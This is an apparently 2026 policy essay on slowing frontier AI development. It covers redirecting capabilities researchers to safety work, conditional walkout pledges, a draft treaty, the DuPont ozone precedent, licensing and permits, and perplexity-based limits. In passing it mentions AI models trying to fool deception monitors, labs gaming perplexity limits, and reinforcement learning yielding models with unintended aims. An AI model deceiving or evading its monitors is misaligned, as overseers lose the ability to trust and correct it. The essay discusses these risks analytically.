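Pay is an obstacle mainly for researchers who would have to leave their lab. A capabilities researcher who joins her own company's safety team keeps her shares, whereas one who left for a MATS fellowship last autumn would have received $5,000 a month. Better-funded employers are appearing. LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, has commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. With $200 million, it could pay 100 researchers $500,000 a year for four years, but would have nothing left for computers. An Anthropic employee with an average holding would gain $500,000 if the company's share price rose by a little over 1%.

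Computing power may be harder to replace than income. MATS's autumn fellows each had $8,000 a month for it, enough to run about four chips around the clock at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour. Safety researchers inside a lab can use far more, but they have to compete for it with product teams. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to Superalignment, its new safety team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute." OpenAI disbanded the team after he resigned.

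A shortage of mentors limits the number of newcomers. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the program could hardly double in size without many more mentors. Alumni most often said that MATS had given them better research skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30), followed by professional connections (24). Experienced capabilities researchers already have most of these. They would need far less supervision than students, and might be able to supervise others after a few months.

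A capabilities researcher who moves to safety would still need a job. If 500 people left the labs for independent safety organizations at the same time, they would nearly double the technical safety field, and most of its organizations are small and would struggle to hire them all. Transfers within a lab avoid this problem because the lab already has offices, chips and a payroll.

Status is harder to measure. A researcher who leaves frontier work may fear that her colleagues will think she couldn't keep up. But frontier work could lose its high status. Scher and colleagues expect that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job, so rules that made dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect even without severe punishments. Fossil fuel companies still find engineers, though, which suggests that a bad reputation mainly forces companies to pay more for talent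 rather than preventing them from hiring.

Many researchers also doubt that the risk is large. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the others presumably saw less reason to change careers. Arguments alone may not persuade them, since several prominent researchers have debated the subject for years without changing their minds. Bengio dismissed colleagues' warnings for a long time. He now attributes this to motivated reasoning and says the release of ChatGPT changed his mind.

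Others accept that the danger is real but don't think leaving would reduce it. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. More money or a better job elsewhere would do little to address that worry.

### How much a transfer would change

Suppose the labs have 5,000 capabilities researchers, 600 people work on technical safety, and 300 people move from capabilities to safety. The safety field grows by 50%, while capabilities research loses 6% of its staff. If progress in each field depends on the percentage change in its workforce, nearly all the benefit comes from the additional safety research, and training 300 capable newcomers would do almost as much good.

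The slowdown would be larger if the 300 came from the few hundred people who are critical to frontier work. A program meant to slow the labs should therefore concentrate on these people, but they would also have to turn down the largest offers. The slowdown would still last only until the labs replaced them, unless a rule also limited what their successors could do.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

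A researcher can also move to safety and continue to advance capabilities. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version of the method in 2017, partly because they wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. OpenAI later applied it to language models in three steps:

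1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict the rankings.
3. The first model practices on new requests, and the training process strengthens whatever earns a high score from the second.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used a very similar method. A technique that began partly as safety research had helped turn an awkward research tool into a consumer product, whose success intensified the race between AI labs.

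Other safety research has also helped developers build AI systems. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. This makes the model less harmful and replaces human ratings with much cheaper AI ratings. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a model, found a mechanism that lets models continue patterns in a text. Engineers elsewhere then used a test based on that mechanism to design a faster type of model.

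People who count such work as safety research point out that a model that ignores its instructions can't be safe. Labs are also much quicker to adopt a safety method if it improves their products. Christiano has defended the work on human feedback by arguing that holding it back would only have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more sudden.

The argument against counting research on instruction-following as safety research is that companies would have paid for it anyway. A lab has a strong commercial reason to make its models follow instructions, so a foundation or government that funds this research may only be saving the lab money. The lab has much less reason to pay for evidence that its next model is too dangerous to release. Research that looks for such evidence is a better use of public money, and it is also more likely to slow a lab down.

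A redirection program should not rely on job titles. A researcher who moves from pretraining to human feedback may speed up AI as much as before, and a lab that received money for each safety researcher could rename some of its teams. The Department of Energy counted many people who had never worked on weapons as weapons scientists, and "safety researcher" is an even vaguer category.

### Staying or leaving

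In an October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged the labs' employees to resign. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the argument that a careful company or country has to build advanced AI first, since he thinks none of them is ready to do so safely. He wrote that LawZero, his AI safety nonprofit, needs time and people.

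Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. He told Fortune (2026) in January that the labs see their own position similarly and think only a company at the frontier can do any good with AI. He heads an organization that is hiring, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave.

The value of staying at a lab depends on what a researcher can do there. Someone who can delay an unsafe release, or tell an outside evaluator what went wrong, may do more for safety than she could at a nonprofit. A pretraining researcher who stays to be a good influence still makes the models more capable, so her staying helps only if her influence outweighs that.

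Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly." He said that many of his colleagues had accepted the AI race as inevitable and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

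*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that people had left labs with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Coxon's resignation may therefore have made it easier for others to speak, which a quiet transfer to the safety team wouldn't have done.

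Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. He wants the public to be able to see how fast the labs are advancing, because he doubts there will be political support for slowing them while only insiders know. Neither departure is quite what a redirection program would aim for, because Coxon gave up capabilities research but, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), decided to leave the industry altogether, and Benton was already working on safety.

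OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made staying look riskier. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said it had investigated Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

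The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. The three feared that the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

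Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work. Either way, a capabilities researcher considering a move to safety now has to take into account that the new job may involve telling outsiders things her employer would rather keep private. A redirection program could reduce the financial risk by guaranteeing her income if she loses her job in a dispute over safety, though someone would have to decide which disputes qualify.

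### A pledge that depends on others

A researcher who stops work alone gives up a great deal and barely slows capabilities research. A proposal from May 2026 tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. Researchers at the leading American and Chinese labs would promise to stop capabilities work for a fixed number of months, but only if enough of their colleagues made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges at each lab, without naming the lab, so people could see whether the threshold was close.

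The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 50 would stop if at least 200 people did so in total, 150 would stop if at least 300 did, 250 if at least 400 did, and 300 if at least 800 did. The other 250 would never stop. Without a pledge, nobody stops because nobody is willing to go first.

| Threshold for the pledge | Researchers willing to sign | Result |
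|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | Nothing happens |
| 300 | 200 | Nothing happens |
| 400 | 450 | 450 people stop work |
| 500 | 450 | Nothing happens |
| 800 | 750 | Nothing happens |

Only a threshold between 400 and 450 works here. The organizers can't see these preferences, so the proposal would begin with an anonymous survey about the conditions under which people would take part.

The example also shows how easily a pledge could collapse. If 51 of the 450 signers changed their minds on the day, only 399 would stop work. The people who had insisted on at least 400 would then go back, leaving no more than 200, and then everyone else would return too. Signers have good reason to hesitate because their employers could fire them. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas and generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Chinese researchers might face consequences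 from their government as well as their employer.

The proposal's author thinks a pledge would have some value even if it never took effect. Many signatures would show that many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, which signing "Pacing the Frontier" didn't require. Few signatures would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself, although researchers might also decline to sign because they were afraid or doubted that the website would keep their names secret.

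Even a successful walkout would last only a few months, and labs whose researchers hadn't joined could use the time to catch up. The walkout might still give governments a reason to act. But the pledge gives researchers no lasting stake in a slower course, unlike a yearly payment that continues for as long as the labs hold back.

### What a treaty would demand of researchers

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research rather than leave the decision to individuals. Article VIII covers research into better training methods and AI chips, and into ways of training models outside monitored facilities. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would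 remain legal.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later draft covers such research only if it would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

Safety research would fall on both sides of this line. A better way to detect deception in a model would probably be legal, but a new form of learning from human feedback might not be if it also made models much more capable. Capabilities researchers who moved to safety would often need a ruling before starting a project, and the officials who gave it would face the same disagreement about what counts as safety.

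Article IX explains how governments would check that people obeyed. Each country would have an agency that stayed in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, punished violations, and gave people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The international body could also monitor whether former capabilities researchers had jobs and where they worked. The earlier draft would have had it monitor their whereabouts too. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present. Auditors could work inside organizations that had previously done AI research.

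The drafters cite the ISTC, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for monitoring employment and as evidence that incentives can complement penalties. They also cite the American program that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as an example of controlling researchers "by simply paying them well." But neither article provides for payments. The draft requires penalties strong enough to deter people, and the drafters note that these may need to be severe. Elsewhere the draft offers whistleblowers protection and incentives, but it does not specify who would support a researcher who lost her career by obeying the law.

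That is a weakness even for someone who cares only about enforcement. The ISTC could keep track of weapons scientists partly because they wanted its grants and filled in its forms. A researcher who gets nothing from the treaty except interviews has a reason to avoid the officials, and perhaps to move to a country that hasn't signed. A yearly payment to everyone who registers would make monitoring easier, and if the payments ended with the treaty, researchers would have a stake in keeping it.

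### When AI does the research

Moving researchers to safety will slow the labs' capabilities work less as AI takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

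If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for most of the increase, Anthropic would still advance at half to three quarters of its present speed without AI's help. Researchers and AI systems depend on each other, so this fraction is not the share of the work that people do. Suppose 100 researchers each direct 50 AI agents, and ten move to safety. If the remaining 90 can each direct 56 agents, the lab loses almost no research. If nobody can manage more than 50, then 500 agents have nobody to direct them and the lab loses a tenth of its research. For now, losing a key person may set a lab back more than it used to, but every lab is trying to make its agents need less direction.

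AI agents could also make the researchers who move to safety more useful. A former capabilities researcher could direct 50 agents on safety experiments if she had the computing power to run them. Moving researchers without also moving computing power will therefore achieve less and less. OpenAI's Superalignment team was trying to automate much of its own research, and Anthropic's alignment team is now trying to do the same.

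Scher and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. An early system might be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, while a more capable one might be too dangerous to trust with them. Their own treaty has a related difficulty, because its rules are designed mainly to prevent the training of new models. They wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, and warned that checking what those models were used for would be much harder. To enforce Article VIII today, a government would have to check that too, because interviewing a researcher reveals little about what thousands of AI agents have tried since the last interview.

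## Making labs profit from a slower course

Pledges and interviews aimed at researchers will achieve less as AI agents take over their work, so what companies gain from going fast will matter more. Companies sometimes come to profit from a rule that restricts them. The usual example is DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-damaging chemicals, which fought limits on them for more than a decade and then supported a treaty to cut their production.

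### How DuPont came to support the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are nonflammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. The company disputed the theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

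DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s and largely gave up around 1980. Some worked, but they would have cost several times as much, and nobody would pay more while CFCs stayed legal. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont's main European competitors faced much weaker limits. In 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to oppose further rules.

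In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The following year the industry alliance accepted the idea of an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont backed limits too. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their output in stages by the late 1990s. In a letter to three senators in early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists had found that ozone was also thinning over North America and Europe, the company announced that it would stop. Governments later agreed to end production in industrial countries by 1996.

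DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue. An environmental group had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and members of Congress were proposing limits for American companies alone. A treaty would be better for DuPont than US regulation alone, because it would also bind the company's European rivals. And once limits made CFCs scarce, customers would have a reason to buy substitutes, which DuPont said in 1986 it could have ready in about five years.

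Historians disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasize profit, because the treaty let DuPont replace a cheap commodity with more expensive chemicals that fewer companies could make. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, rejects the popular story that DuPont supported limits because it already had a lead in substitutes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more credit to science and diplomacy, though he recalls that some Europeans suspected a commercial plot.

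The order of events supports Parson's view on substitutes, because DuPont's main research effort came after it expected limits. Profit alone also can't easily explain the company's sudden change of mind in March 1988, since its commercial prospects can't have changed much in three weeks. The new evidence must have mattered, whether through conscience, reputation or fear of lawsuits. But expected profit probably made it much easier for DuPont to act on that evidence.

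The American rules then gave the producers an extra reward. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave five companies free production quotas based on their 1986 output. Prices would rise as supply fell, and the agency estimated that the companies could collect between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion in windfall profits by the end of the century. Congress responded with a tax from January 1990. It started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, more than the chemicals had cost, and rose in later years. The tax moved much of the windfall to the Treasury and made substitutes competitive sooner.

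By 1993 DuPont had spent heavily on substitutes for CFCs, which gave it a stake in the CFC ban. It planned to stop making CFCs for the American market at the end of 1994, a year before the deadline, but the EPA asked it to continue through 1995 so that drivers could still get their car air conditioners serviced.

### Who gains when a rule limits supply

The windfall Congress taxed is a scarcity rent, the extra profit existing producers earn because a rule limits supply. An invented example shows when producers should welcome such a rule. Two firms make the same product at a cost of 20 a unit. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell.

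A firm that makes q₁ units while the other makes q₂ earns q₁ × (80 − q₁ − q₂), so its most profitable output is q₁ = (80 − q₂)/2. When both firms choose this way, each makes 80/3, or about 26.7 units. Together they make more than would maximize their combined profit, because each ignores how its extra units lower the other's price. A cap on total output, split equally between the firms, corrects this.

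| Rule | Total output | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 53.3 | 46.7 | 711 |
| Cap of 40 | 40 | 60 | 800 |
| Cap of 26.7 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 711 |
| Cap of 20 | 20 | 80 | 600 |
| Cap of 40 and a tax of 10 a unit | 40 | 60 | 600 |

The cap of 40 gives the firms the profit they could have earned as a cartel, and their customers pay for it. In this example, the firms gain from any cut of less than half their output and lose from a deeper one. Incumbents may therefore support a mild limit, but that is little evidence that they would accept the limit safety requires.

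The last row shows the effect of a windfall tax. Output can't rise above the cap and the firms have no reason to go below it, so the price stays at 60 and the tax comes entirely out of their profits. Any tax above about 4.4 a unit leaves them worse off than they were with no cap. Taxing the windfall is fairer to the public, but it removes the firms' reason to support the cap. Congress imposed its tax after the CFC makers had accepted the treaty. AI labs that know this history may want a guarantee against a similar tax.

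The bigger problem is that most pacing proposals limit progress rather than output. A law that capped the computing power labs could use to serve customers would make AI scarce and raise its price, but one that delays the next model leaves labs free to sell more of the current one. A delay could even lower prices, because customers pay a leading lab extra for having a better model, and competitors will catch up if the leader can't improve its model.

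The leader would still save money on development. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes in 100 a year, spends 30 on serving customers and 50 on its next model, and keeps 20. A pause cuts development spending to 10, so its profit rises to 60. After two years its rivals have models just as good, and it has to halve its prices to keep its customers, so it takes in 50 and keeps only 10. A lab in this position would profit from a short pause and lose from a long one, whereas a lab that started out behind might be happy for the pause to continue.

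A limit on progress also becomes more tempting to break over time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that labs would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use. A company that broke the limit could then quickly catch up to where it would have been without it, and thieves could pass the unused methods to others. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, there was less to gain from going back to CFCs each year, because more CFC plants had closed and more factories had bought equipment designed for the new gases.

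### Designs that could give labs a stake

The simplest arrangement lets labs keep selling their existing models, which brings in income without the cost of racing to replace each one. A column at Semafor argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, although the world would need more data centers. That would suit companies with long contracts for computing power. Whether it gives a lab a stake in the slowdown depends on what the lab expected to earn in the race. A lab that expected to win would see years of steady sales as a poor substitute. Those sales would also last only if unrestricted developers elsewhere didn't offer something better.

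A government could protect those sales by requiring a license to develop or sell advanced models. If it gives licenses to existing labs for free, the way CFC makers got their quotas, customers pay higher prices and the labs gain protection from new competitors. If it auctions the licenses, the government collects most of the value of that protection instead.

A valuable license also gives its owner something to lose. Suppose a license is worth $5 billion a year for ten years. A lab that could make $20 billion by secretly training a forbidden model would risk losing $50 billion (ignoring interest), so cheating would pay only if the lab's chance of getting caught were below 40%. Banking provides some evidence for this effect. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks whose charters were worth more, because they faced less competition, took fewer risks.

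Critics think the labs want protection far more than restraint. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) accuses the American companies of using fear of superintelligence to get relief from competing with each other and shelter from China. Licensing is the design most open to this suspicion. A license could serve both safety and the labs' profits, as CFC quotas served both the environment and producers, but it would serve only profits if it kept out competitors without slowing the lab that held it.

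Governments could also buy safety work from the labs, as the US government bought stockpile stewardship from its weapons laboratories. This would give labs a customer for something other than capability, at taxpayers' expense. To avoid paying for research that a lab would have done anyway, a government could offer a large prize for a defined result that nobody has yet produced, such as a monitor that reliably detects deception in new models. The winner would have to publish the result.

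Vaccines provide a precedent. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if companies could meet set standards. Companies supplied the vaccines, but their products were already well advanced, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to start new research. A safety prize would be harder to award, because testing whether a vaccine works is much easier than testing whether a monitor would catch a model that is trying to fool it.

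Rules that require testing create a market for testing companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company. They would check its safety practices and track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Labs would presumably pay for much of this work eventually and pass the cost on to customers. In return, they would gain credibility with regulators, insurers and buyers. The testing companies would have the clearest stake, because they would lose business if the rules disappeared.

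But a tester whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, India, factories hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, the regulator instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as clean, and the factories polluted less. A similar system for AI would pay evaluators with money from every lab but let no lab choose its own.

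Labs could also do safety research together. Each would pay a share and get results it would otherwise have had to produce alone, without worrying that a rival was saving money by doing less. Since 1984, American law has made this easier by reducing the antitrust damages companies can face over a joint research venture if they register it. Fourteen chipmakers formed such a venture, Sematech, in 1987, and the government paid about half its cost. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership led the companies to spend about $300 million less on research. That may have been an efficient saving for chipmakers, but an AI lab could spend the money it saved on capabilities.

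Joint research can also become an excuse for delay. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research agreement since the 1950s to slow the introduction of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Antitrust protection for AI safety research should therefore cover sharing results, but not agreements about how soon to adopt them. An agreement between labs to slow down together would need separate permission.

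A more ambitious idea is to make winning matter less. In a charter from 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. Labs could give each other similar promises in money or shares. In Gan's model of the race, a month of delay has to reduce the danger by 8.25% before a lab will accept it, and almost all of that comes from the fear of losing a prize worth half the industry's value. If three labs agreed to split half of the prize equally whoever won, the formula would give:

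3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.25 = 4.5%

If the labs split the whole prize, the requirement would fall to 0.75%. Nobody outside the labs would have to pay anything, and each lab would be insured against losing. But companies that pool their profits also have little reason to compete on price, so antitrust law would normally forbid the arrangement. The agreement would also be hardest to enforce once one lab had won and owed the others a fortune.

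### Giving the public shares

Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence* describes OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a national Public Wealth Fund, which would give the public a financial interest in AI. AI companies would provide part of the initial money. The fund would invest long-term in AI developers and in the companies that use their products, and pay the returns to citizens.

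The labs' gain would depend on how the fund gets its shares. If the labs donate new shares, their existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company, and the labs get goodwill in return. If the government buys shares from employees, taxpayers pay, and those employees have less to lose from a slowdown. The proposal is more about sharing the gains from AI than about pacing it.

Public ownership could turn voters against a slowdown. If a public fund owned 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic, its stake would be worth about $275 billion at the labs' November 2026 values, or around $800 for each American. A law that halved the labs' value would cost each American $400 on paper, and the labs could tell voters so. A fund invested in the whole economy would carry less of this risk, because its owners would also lose money if an AI accident damaged other businesses, and they would have no reason to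 care which lab won the race. The breadth of OpenAI's proposed fund is therefore an advantage.

Shares could slow the labs more directly if they came with votes. A public trustee with enough votes could refuse to approve a dangerous training run. But the trustee would have to answer to someone other than the people receiving the dividends, or it would be tempted, like any other shareholder, to put profit ahead of safety.

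The April paper got a mixed reception. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the paper a real improvement on vaguer documents and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he contrasted these ideas with the lobbying of Leading the Future, the network of super PACs that OpenAI's president helps fund. Other critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism."

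### Plan A and the labs' profits

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, is a good test of these designs because the group has had to explain how it would affect the labs' profits, in an argument with Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab. Krier complained that the plan takes away the labs' intellectual property and then assumes this has little effect on their earnings.

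In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denied assuming this. It said that, compared with a largely unrestricted race, the slowdown and the forced publication of research would "dramatically cut AI company profits" in the short run but make them much greater in the slightly longer run, because in the race everyone would probably be dead.

Krier also argued that the plan would make a small group of officials decide which research is permissible and would give the state powerful tools of control. He warned that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from inventing better algorithms, and said that capping the frontier to spread AI more widely was like using rent control to increase the housing supply. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity.

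The AI Futures Project replied that discouraging new algorithms was "a feature, not a bug," because nobody can make the world forget a dangerous discovery. It rejected the charge of central planning because private companies would still compete, the public could inspect the regulators' evidence, and more companies would reach the frontier. It also said that ten extra years would allow more trial and error than a race that might last months.

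Krier was wrong to say the plan assumes the labs would lose almost nothing. But removing the commercial reward for better algorithms does give the companies that sell them an obvious reason to fight the plan. One commenter on the response thought the labs would use their influence over governments to obstruct the plan, dodge its rules or spread doubt, as tobacco companies did about cigarettes.

The promise of higher long-run profits matters only to people who think the danger is large. Suppose a lab's owners care only about money and get nothing after a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is p in a race and q with a slowdown. They should accept the slowdown if it leaves them at least (1 − p)/(1 − q) of the profits they would have made in a race that went well. The probabilities in the table are invented.

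| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance with a slowdown | Largest share of profits the owners should give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 21% |
| 75% | 10% | 72% |

An owner who fears for her own life should accept much larger losses, but one who plans to sell her shares next year may accept almost none, because she would bear the immediate fall in price and someone else would get the later profits. Only investors who are both very worried and very patient are therefore likely to support a "dramatic" cut.

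Plan A creates scarcity rents that could pay for the labs' consent. It includes several cap-and-trade regimes, in which the government limits the total amount of something, such as computing power, and companies trade permits to use a share of it. Krier notes that the plan relies on permit revenue to fund its payments to citizens, which are supposed to reach $1 million a year for each American by 2035. The public gets the rent if the government sells the permits, but the government could instead give some of them to the labs, which would then keep the rent from those permits.

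The share of permits that would have to be free to protect profits depends on the industry. Lawrence Goulder and colleagues estimated in 2010 that, under an American limit on carbon emissions, giving away less than 15% of the permits would generally protect the profits of the worst-hit industries, which could pass much of their higher costs on to customers. In the example of the two firms, a permit under the cap of 40 would sell for 40, the difference between the price and the cost of a unit, so all the permits together would be worth 1,600. The firms made 1,422 between them before the cap, so they would need 89% of the permits for free to break even. With a cap of 20, even getting all the permits for free wouldn't be enough.

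Frontier labs are few and expect large profits, so they may be more like the two firms than the polluters. A government could give them most of the permits at first and sell a larger share each year, as long as it announced the schedule at the start. Citizens would have to wait for their payments, much as German taxpayers paid coal companies before seeing any benefit.

Another concession would let the labs keep more secrets. According to the AI Futures Project, the plan doesn't depend on total research transparency and is also consistent with a weaker version that filters what companies publish. The labs would surely prefer the weaker version and be more willing to agree to it, but the secrets they kept would also give them more to race over.

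Fear of a worse alternative may influence labs more than any payment, as it seems to have done with DuPont. The AI Futures Project points out that the president can already use emergency powers over industry to take control of a company's work, or block a model's release with export controls, without the public seeing why. It argues that transparency would make this power harder to abuse. A lab might give up a good deal of profit for predictable rules, but only if it expects the government to intervene anyway.

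### Whose limit?

The labs have started to propose limits themselves. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all labs promise not to develop models beyond a shared limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

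OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. These scores are losses, since perplexity can't go below 1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

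Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into company policy on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as part of keeping people in control, and commits just as firmly to building smarter AI. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and passing each one would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify who would check that labs obey or what would happen if one didn't.

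The proposal gives labs a stake in safety research. If a lab can't release a more capable model until someone has built a better monitor, that monitor is worth as much to the lab as the delay is costing it, and the lab has a strong incentive to pay for one. It also has an incentive to accept the first monitor that seems to pass, so somebody else would have to decide when a milestone has been met.

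Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which he rated on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

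| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models in the table differ mainly in their reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss. A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's other objections concern how labs would react. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a lab could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good, at almost no cost. He also thinks labs would shift effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

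Larsen and colleagues illustrate the gaming problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that appears in the test. Auditors would notice that trick but might struggle with subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think OpenAI's limit would be better than none if a reasonable third party enforced it.

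Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as they did at the frontier of such models. If the leading labs are similar, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect might be smaller, because labs with no other way to advance would probably put more into reinforcement learning than they did in the past.

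The measure OpenAI chose suits it less now than it would have in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set in 2023 would hardly have affected most of its progress. But its pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and a limit just below today's scores would restrict it. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing the scores.

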